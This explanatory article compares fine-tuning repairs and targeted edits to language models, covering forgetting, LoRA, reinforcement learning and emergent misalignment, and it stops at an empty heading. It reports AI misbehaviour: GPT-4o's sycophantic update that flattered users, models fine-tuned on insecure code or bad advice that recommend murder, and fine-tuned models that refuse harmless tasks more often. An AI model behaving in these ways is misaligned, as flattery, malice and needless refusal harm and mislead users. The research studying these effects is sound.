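# Fine-Tuning Repairs and Targeted Edits to Language Models: Which Has Fewer Side Effects?

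## What are the two kinds of repair, and what counts as a side effect?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A finished model may give out-of-date facts, flatter its users or refuse harmless requests. Developers can correct such faults in two broad ways. A fine-tuning repair trains the model further on examples or rewards chosen to correct the fault. A targeted edit changes a specific part of the model, such as a few weights, a few neurons or a direction in the signals passing through the network. Researchers often call targeted edits surgical, which implies that they remove the fault and disturb little else. Testing this claim requires some knowledge of what is inside a model and a definition of "disturb".

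### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for acting on model internals, describes their parts. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model common in this research). Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward network, or MLP. The attention block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For example, when the model reads "The chief executive of Northgate is", heads can carry information about "Northgate" forward to "is". The MLP works on each token position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and, when active, adds a vector to the output. Researchers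 therefore often treat MLPs as a kind of memory, with the pattern as the key and the added vector as the content.

The attention and MLP blocks each add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. If x is the vector entering a layer and a is the output of the attention block, the vector leaving the layer is x + a + MLP(x + a), ignoring some rescaling. This running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can split a prediction into the contributions of individual components, and can also add their own.

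Training sets a model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and the current prompt. A change to the weights is permanent, while a change to the activations lasts only as long as the developer keeps applying it. Activations are hard to read directly because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break activations into many rarely active features, which people can often interpret.

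### The repairs

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places both fine-tuning and model editing in post-training, the stage after a model's first long training run on bulk text.

Fine-tuning repairs differ in what the developer supplies. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of answers with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the reward is a score from people, another model or an automatic check. In all three, the training algorithm determines which weights to change, and by default it can change any of them.

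LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is still a fine-tuning repair, because developers commonly attach it to every layer and don't need to know where the fault is.

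Targeted edits come in three sorts. Locate-and-edit methods (the best known are ROME and MEMIT) find the weights that appear to store a fact and change them with a calculated update. Activation steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model runs, or turns a feature up or down, without changing the weights. Targeted tuning is ordinary training restricted to a few components chosen by analyzing the model's internals. It uses the same algorithm as fine-tuning and counts as a targeted edit only because someone has chosen which components to train.

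### The case for debugging without retraining

Orgad, Barez and colleagues give the usual argument for targeted edits in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults, so a developer who could find the components behind a fault might fix only those and leave the rest of the model alone. They have in mind routine maintenance such as bug fixes and policy updates, and they concede that such repairs are "not yet fully practical". Most of the methods need access to a model's weights and activations, which the company debugging a proprietary model has but outside users do not.

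Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose diagnostic model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, a common cause in that age group. The doctor knows that this assumption fails for the small group the patient belongs to and asks for a correction. A good repair would change the diagnosis for similar patients and still let the model suggest iron deficiency for others. The paper is a research proposal and does not present a working system. It treats an ordinary wrong answer as enough reason for a repair, whereas much other interpretability work is motivated by the worry that models have hidden goals.

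Evidence on how this kind of debugging goes in practice is limited. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP had two known faults. It could classify a picture by the words printed over it instead of the object in it, and its job predictions shifted towards lower-status ones when a man was swapped for a woman. Participants first saw which sparse-autoencoder features had contributed most to a wrong prediction, then used sliders to adjust each feature from off to double strength. All eight corrected both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second, although seven had never used steering before. One participant fixed the printed-word fault without working out what it was.

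The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because both faults were visible to the naked eye and a "fix" meant correcting the prediction for an individual image. Three participants worried that changing one component would affect others, three that correcting single cases would not generalise, and two that heavy steering would degrade the model overall. One asked for a global score to judge whether a local fix was worth its effects elsewhere.

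### Three ways for a repair to go wrong

Those worries correspond to three separate failures. Leakage is a change in behaviour or knowledge that the repair was not meant to affect. Failed propagation occurs when the repair does not spread to everything that ought to change with it. Capability damage is a loss of general ability.

Take an invented bicycle maker, Northgate, whose best-known product is the Kestrel. Daniel Okoro has just replaced Maria Voss as chief executive, and a language model trained on older text still names Voss. A good repair would give these results:

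| Question | Answer after a good repair | Failure if the answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the chief executive of Northgate? | Okoro (was Voss) | The repair itself has failed |
| Who is in charge at Northgate? | Okoro (was Voss) | Failed propagation |
| Who runs the firm that makes the Kestrel? | Okoro (was Voss) | Failed propagation |
| Where was Northgate's chief executive born? | Okoro's birthplace (was Voss's) | Failed propagation |
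| What is Maria Voss's current job? | No longer chief executive of Northgate | Failed propagation |
| Who founded Northgate? | Same as before | Leakage |
| Who runs Northgate's main rival? | Same as before | Leakage |
| What is 17 times 6? | 102, as before | Capability damage, if such errors are general |

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of list into RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits. Four of its six tests check what should change: logical consequences (Voss's job), facts about the new answer (Okoro's birthplace), facts that reach the edited subject through something else (the Kestrel), and other names for the same subject. The other two check what should stay the same: the subject's other relations, such as who the founder is, and the existing right answers when an edit adds another. The paper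 uses "ripple effect" for changes that should follow from an edit, but some later papers also use it for unwanted changes, which are leakage.

The same division applies to behavioural faults. A model trained not to flatter people's poems should also stop flattering their business plans, still praise work that deserves it, and be no worse at arithmetic.

### Four measures

Researchers usually score an edit on efficacy, generalisation and locality. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls these "three competing metrics". Efficacy is success on the edited request itself, such as answering "Okoro" when asked who the chief executive of Northgate is. Generalisation is success on rephrasings, such as "Who is in charge at Northgate?". Locality is the share of out-of-scope answers, such as the name of the rival's chief executive, that the edit leaves unchanged.

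Benchmarks differ in what they count as a successful edit. On ZsRE, a common question-answering benchmark, the new answer has to be the model's most probable one. On CounterFact, another standard benchmark, it often only has to be more probable than the old one, so a model could pass by ranking Okoro above Voss even if a third name is more probable than either. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score sharply reduces the total. For example, perfect efficacy and generalisation with a locality of 0.1 give 0.25. Generalisation here covers only rephrasings, so the Kestrel question needs a separate test of propagation, which some papers call portability.

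Capability also needs its own measure, usually a broad benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Here, the multiplication question stands in for that benchmark. The usual locality questions can miss capability damage, even if one regards it as leakage on a very large scale. In one set of experiments in Anand's *Sequential knowledge editing* (2026), edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal while some models' MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing.

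### Why less leakage tends to mean less propagation

A surgical repair has to avoid all three failures at once, and avoiding either of the first two makes the other harder to avoid. An update to an MLP acts on every vector the MLP receives, and it acts more strongly the better the vector matches a certain pattern. Li, Xu and Xu (2026) call this pattern the edit's address in *ALOE*. If the address is too narrow, the edit works for "Who is the chief executive of Northgate?" but not for other wordings. If it is too broad, the edit also affects questions about the rival.

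Their own method shows how a strict address can reduce generalisation. It attaches a trained gate to every edit, and after 839 to 1,301 edits its locality was between 0.98 and 1.00, but its generalisation was only 0.22 to 0.47. In one edited model, the gates opened on average to 0.86 (1 being fully open) for the original requests and to 0.06 for rephrasings.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested each edit alone on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found a sharper version of the same tradeoff. AlphaEdit, a locate-and-edit method that constrains its update to protect other knowledge, preserved 93–99% of neighbouring facts of the same kind (like the rivals' chief executives in our example). But it correctly answered only 2–12% of questions that led to the new fact without naming the edited subject, like the Kestrel question. Fine-tuning with LoRA answered 81–89%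 of these questions correctly but preserved only 26–42% of the neighbouring facts.

This is only a tendency. On questions that pass through the new fact to an older one, like the one about Okoro's birthplace, AlphaEdit did better than fine-tuning in Shi's tests (46–53% against 30%). Shi also proposes a modified form of fine-tuning that beats the plain kind on both those questions and locality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on RippleEdits with GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. GLAME did best on both measures.

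AlphaEdit had the most leakage of the five, at 71%, which seems to conflict with Shi's result. The models differ, but the choice of neighbouring facts probably explains much of the discrepancy. Shi asked about the same relation for other subjects (rival firms' chiefs), whereas RippleEdits mostly tests other facts about the same subject (Northgate's founder). Locality scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used.

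### Comparing repairs at equal efficacy

Leaving a model unrepaired causes the fewest side effects, and weak repairs can also cause few. *Cortex* (2026) compares an unedited 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with versions that received 50 edits. The unedited model beats ROME, MEMIT and a fine-tuning method on both locality and MMLU, but gets only 2.9% of the new facts right. In Li and colleagues' tests on another Qwen model, GRACE, which keeps its edits in a lookup table attached to the model, had a locality of 0.97 to 1.00 but an efficacy of only 0.34 to 0.41.

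Most repairs also have a setting that controls how strongly they are applied, such as the number of training steps, the size of a weight update, or the strength of steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that efficacy and side effects generally rise together as this setting increases. They therefore plotted a curve across settings for each adjustable method instead of picking one setting.

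Suppose that, over many edits like Northgate's, repair A succeeds on 40% and preserves 99% of the neighbours, while repair B succeeds on 95% and preserves 90%. A may be more precise, or it may preserve more neighbours only because it changes the model less. We can test this by weakening B until it succeeds on 40%, or strengthening A until it succeeds on 95%, and then comparing how many neighbours each preserves. If A cannot reach 95% at any setting, that is also worth reporting.

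Equal efficacy on the original wording also doesn't by itself make two repairs equivalent. Li and colleagues' method has an efficacy of at least 0.955 throughout, so it would tie on that measure with a repair that also handled every rephrasing. Its locality is excellent partly because its edits seldom activate.

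## What does a fine-tuning repair change besides its target?

A fine-tuning repair can damage abilities unrelated to the fault, because a model's abilities share weights. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Fine-tuning can also spread a behavior to contexts where nobody trained it, as happened in two cases at OpenAI.

### Why new training damages old abilities

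Suppose a developer wants a model to stop flattering people's poems, and trains it on poems paired with frank reviews. For each batch of examples, the training algorithm does the following:

1. It runs the model and records how probable the model finds each token of the frank review.
2. It computes the loss, a number that is higher the less probable the review was.
3. It computes the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for every weight.
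4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

None of these steps measures the model's French. If a weight matters to both French and poetry reviews, the algorithm changes it to improve the reviews, regardless of the effect on the French. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* gives the same explanation: all inputs pass through one shared set of weights, and each update ignores earlier batches.

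A model's original training largely avoids the problem by mixing all kinds of text together. A developer can imitate this by adding original training data to the new data, which researchers call replay. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that the original data is rarely available for modern language models.

### Estimating the damage

For small changes to the weights, a standard approximation gives the effect on the loss for an old task:

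change in old loss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here d is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The gradient g lists the slope of the old loss for each weight, and g·d multiplies each slope by the matching change and adds the results. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how quickly those slopes change as the weights move. The product dᵀHd multiplies the table by the changes on both sides to give a single number (the T means the first d is written as a row).

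Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, drop the first term because long pretraining leaves the gradient close to zero. The damage is then half the squared length of d, multiplied by the curvature of the old loss in the direction of d, so doubling d quadruples the damage. For example, if two weights have second derivatives of 100 and 1 and don't interact, moving the first by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.005.

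The gradient is close to zero only for the average loss over all the original data. The gradient of the loss on French text alone may not be close to zero, and then even a tiny update can improve or worsen the model's French in proportion to the update's size.

Watts and colleagues tested the role of curvature by pretraining small models with a method that favours flat regions, where the loss stays low if the weights shift slightly. They then fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code. Compared at the same loss on code, its loss on the original data rose by 0.1, while that of a conventionally pretrained model rose by 0.5. Using the method for a shorter period reduced forgetting by 31% in a 1-billion-parameter model that they then trained on mathematics. So the damage from a repair depends partly on how the model was pretrained. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also reports that full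 fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, had already built a training method on this idea. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, adds an estimate of the damage to the loss that training minimises:

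total loss = new-task loss + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on the old task. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which approximates the second derivative of the old loss near a minimum but takes much less computation. The developer chooses λ to set how much the old task matters. The penalty is the approximation above with g set to zero and the interactions between weights ignored. It acts like springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights the old task depends on most.

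"Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks" tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights more heavily the more those weights matter to earlier tasks. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits, then trained on the same digits with the pixels shuffled, then on another shuffle. With ordinary training, it lost the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. On a sequence of ten Atari games, where human-level play on every game would score 10, an agent without EWC never scored above 1, while an agent with EWC learned to play several.

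EWC is an early example of retraining that treats weights differently according to what they do, although an algorithm chooses the weights without anyone having to interpret them. Computing F requires examples of the old tasks, which is awkward for a language model with thousands of abilities.

### What large models lose

Recent experiments on large models show losses that a knowledge test can miss. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on mixtures that included legal or medical data, then compared each with its original version on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 16.4% lower on multilingual robustness. All percentages from this study are relative to the original model's score.

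Other losses varied by model family. Supervised fine-tuning cut the verbosity of Llama and Gemma models by 36% and 39%, but that of Qwen models by only 3%. Shorter answers are not necessarily worse, and by the paper's own account, some of the changes are matters of taste. Neither using a larger model nor replacing legal data with general instruction data consistently reduced forgetting.

The training method mattered more. Under matched training conditions, supervised fine-tuning reduced scores by an average of 12.7%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, reduced them by 2.7%. The study did not match the methods on how much they improved legal or medical performance, so DPO's smaller drop may be partly because it taught the model less.

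### LoRA

LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning, as one might expect given how few numbers it trains. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small, older language model, on a series of tasks. Full fine-tuning lost 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost only 0.6. But full fine-tuning still had the higher final average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA had also learned less. Thede and colleagues found the same tradeoff in larger models when they raised LoRA's rank, which lets it train more numbers. This improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting.

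*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found the opposite when it taught clinical guidelines to a Qwen2.5 model. In one setting, LoRA lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by 6.0 points, while full fine-tuning lowered them by 1.9. LoRA also did slightly worse on the medical questions. The paper suggests that LoRA can add a few strong new directions to a weight matrix, nearly at right angles to those already there, which interfere with unrelated tasks. This fits the approximation above, in which damage depends on the direction and size of a change, not on how many parameters the developer trained. LoRA probably limits learning and forgetting together, but not reliably.

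### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a better record. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training, including mathematics and safety tests. For supervised fine-tuning, the answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and an automatic check marked them right or wrong. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points (a negative drop is an improvement):

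| Model | Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
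| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On IFEval, supervised fine-tuning produced a larger gain than reinforcement learning, so comparing their side effects is not quite fair. On Countdown, reinforcement learning produced more than twice the gain of supervised fine-tuning with no loss elsewhere, so its advantage there cannot be due to the model learning less.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) addressed the fairness problem by comparing the best tradeoffs each method could reach. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, varying the training settings. As the new skill improved, scores on older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the models trained on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on the science questions produced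 the same tradeoff in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves a model's answers from its original ones. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

The sum runs over possible answers y, with p₀(y) the original model's probability for an answer and p(y) the fine-tuned model's.

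Their toy experiment shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep the KL divergence low. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for an 8 it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 on each. One supervised version of the task labels every even digit "0". If training raises "0" to 0.96 and leaves 0.01 on each of the others, the KL divergence is about 2.1. Reinforcement learning rewards all five answers, so it doesn't push the network away from any of them.

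In this experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting of another task, identifying items of clothing, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. Supervised training on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. Chen and colleagues also greatly reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning by having the model generate new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

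The size of the change to the weights was a much worse predictor, explaining 34% to 58% of the variation in the toy experiment. The highest figure came from weighting each change by its Fisher information, much as EWC does. Earlier research had suggested that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding in a low-precision number format. With more precise numbers, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was identical. A repair can therefore have few side effects without being confined to a small part of the model.

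KL divergence only partly explains forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. For example, when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, using answers from the larger model produced a higher KL divergence than using the smaller model's own original answers (48.4 against 39.3) but a smaller drop on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6).

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used for chemistry questions before and after training. About 68% of the original heads remained in use after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning model also forgot less despite a larger KL divergence. This seems to contradict *RL's Razor*, but they measured divergence on the old tasks, not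 the new one. They also applied reinforcement learning on top of the supervised model. Because chemistry was the new task, the retained heads are only indirect evidence about older abilities.

In practice, reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model already produces occasionally. A model whose training data never mentioned Daniel Okoro will almost never name him as Northgate's chief executive, which leaves no correct answers to reward. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the model his name, though teaching new facts this way risks making it hallucinate more.

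### Suppressed or erased?

After fine-tuning, a model may stop doing something it is still able to do. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then, in one experiment, fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped writing sequences with the removed rules, but when those rules appeared in the input, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next. Their internal representations of the removed rules began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

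Halving the learning rate, the size of each training step, doubles the time before the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time before the representations decay. Slower training should therefore give developers more time to suppress a behaviour without eroding much else. A transformer trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

Some abilities lost in a fine-tuning repair may be recoverable with little retraining, but the fault the repair was meant to fix may also be hidden instead of gone.

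### Refusals

Developers usually use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and further fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that this happens even when the training data is benign and the person doing the training doesn't intend it. Chen and colleagues cite that result as their reason for testing on two safety datasets, but they average their published performance drops over all the untrained tasks and don't report refusals separately.

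Thede and colleagues measured refusals and found changes in both directions. After DPO on the legal mixture, refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama and Gemma models became more likely to refuse harmless tasks with incomplete instructions, and their compliance fell by 17.5% and 54.9% respectively. General instruction data weakened refusals of unsafe requests more than legal data did, so the specialised subject matter was not the cause. Although DPO did so well on average, it still had side effects on safety.

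### The goblins

Benchmarks can detect a lost ability but are poor at detecting a new habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that developed over several generations of its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The company was not especially alarmed at the time, but staff looked for a cause when the increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

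They found that the words were concentrated in conversations where the user had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. The instructions explained some of the difference, but they did not mention goblins.

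OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets, which nobody had intended. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in those answers, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions, though from a much lower starting rate.

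There was also a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning made the words more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI reused some model answers as data for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as an overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

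OpenAI responded with four measures:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers.
- It removed the reward that favoured them.
- It filtered training data containing creature words.
- It added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and had the habit even without the Nerdy personality.

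The first three of these changed the product or future training, and the fourth changed the prompt. None edited the model's internals. The prompt instruction was rather blunt, and as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it banned the six creatures by name along with all "other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

OpenAI's evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is strong but circumstantial. The two rates rose together, but the company does not describe a comparison run without the reward, which would have settled whether the training caused the spread. The harm was trivial. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is a much more serious form of spread.

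### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had a worse problem with a reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

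OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment separating the causes.

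Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the other results. It has since promised to add such a test, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

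By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is a very safe repair because it returns the model to a state people have already used, but this one also discarded everything else in the update.

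## Why can training on one narrow task change a model's behaviour everywhere?

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. They had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to praise Nazis and recommend murder in conversations unrelated to code.

If a repair could have this effect, that would matter far more than losing a few points on a benchmark. But in most of the experiments, researchers deliberately made the training data harmful, which no developer would do in a repair, so the results need careful interpretation.

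### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several follow-ups. The training data were 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant replies, without comment, with code that contains a security flaw. For example, a function that should copy a file also gives everyone permission to alter the copy. The users' requests never mention security.

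After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new tasks, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and what to do about a husband the user has had enough of. They sampled many answers to each question and had a separate GPT-4o judge score each one for harm from 0 to 100. They counted 20% of the coherent answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original model. One answer about the husband suggested hiring a hitman. GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same training.

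The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. The researchers had picked those eight because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the same researchers had registered in advance. The format matters too. Asking for the answer as a Python string, which makes the prompt look more like the training data, raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code.

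### The controls

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with models trained on three other datasets:

- Secure code, written in reply to the same requests, did not cause broad misalignment.
- Examples of obeying harmful requests produced a model that obeyed harmful requests, but it did not volunteer malicious answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model did roughly the reverse, and usually still refused openly harmful requests.
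- The same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security.

The last control is the most informative. The assistant's answers are identical to those in the original data, so the code cannot be the whole cause, but they imply something different about the assistant. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes the same flaw for a teacher is being helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model carries the apparent intent behind the answers into other tasks.

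The educational reason may partly hide the effect instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment and got almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when they put the questions inside a request for class materials, the educational version of GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. With the same request, the rate stayed near zero for the secure-code model and was 0.3% for the educational version of GPT-4o.

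### Cleaner replications

Training on insecure code produces the effect only weakly in smaller models (the misalignment rate in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B stayed below 10%), and some of the damaged models answer everyday questions with code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters then gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. The effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. It also appeared when the researchers trained a single rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, on one weight matrix. So restricting a repair to very few weights doesn't by itself keep its effects narrow.

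Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment. When a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, the model became misaligned on other questions, although nobody had shown it an example of a bad answer. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in the experiments described earlier, but it evidently doesn't prevent misalignment when the reward favours bad answers.

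### Why the general solution wins

Suppose a model trains on thousands of medical questions with harmful answers. It could learn to give bad medical advice, or to give bad advice on any subject. Both rules fit the data because every question is medical, so the loss doesn't favour the narrow rule that a person would have in mind.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why training settles on the general rule. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear direction in their activations, which represents misalignment in general and which researchers can use to control misaligned behaviour. A direction for the narrow behaviour also exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. To reach it, they had to add a penalty based on the KL divergence, the measure of how far a model's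 answers have moved from the original ones:

total loss = task loss + λ · KL(trained model, original model)

As in elastic weight consolidation, the developer chooses λ to set how much the penalty counts.

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions and found that the general one had a lower loss, held up better when perturbed, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the sort of text used in pretraining. It also needs a smaller change to the weights, according to a summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). Training reduces the loss in small steps, so it is likely to reach a nearby solution with a low loss before a more distant one with a higher loss. Experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

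Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer one model towards a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found no strong run that both matched the usual training loss and led to better behaviour elsewhere. This result fits Soligo and colleagues' account.

The narrow solution is also fragile. Kaczér and colleagues report that misalignment spread again in Soligo and colleagues' experiments after a little more training without the penalty. In Kaczér and colleagues' own tests, the penalty prevented emergent misalignment but also largely stopped models from learning the narrow bad behaviour. It interfered, too, with a harmless arithmetic task whose answers differed greatly from what the original model would have written. They computed the divergence on the fine-tuning examples, so the penalty counteracted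 the change that training was supposed to make. A developer using the penalty for a repair would face the same problem, because a large λ protects the rest of the model by weakening the repair.

### The toxic persona

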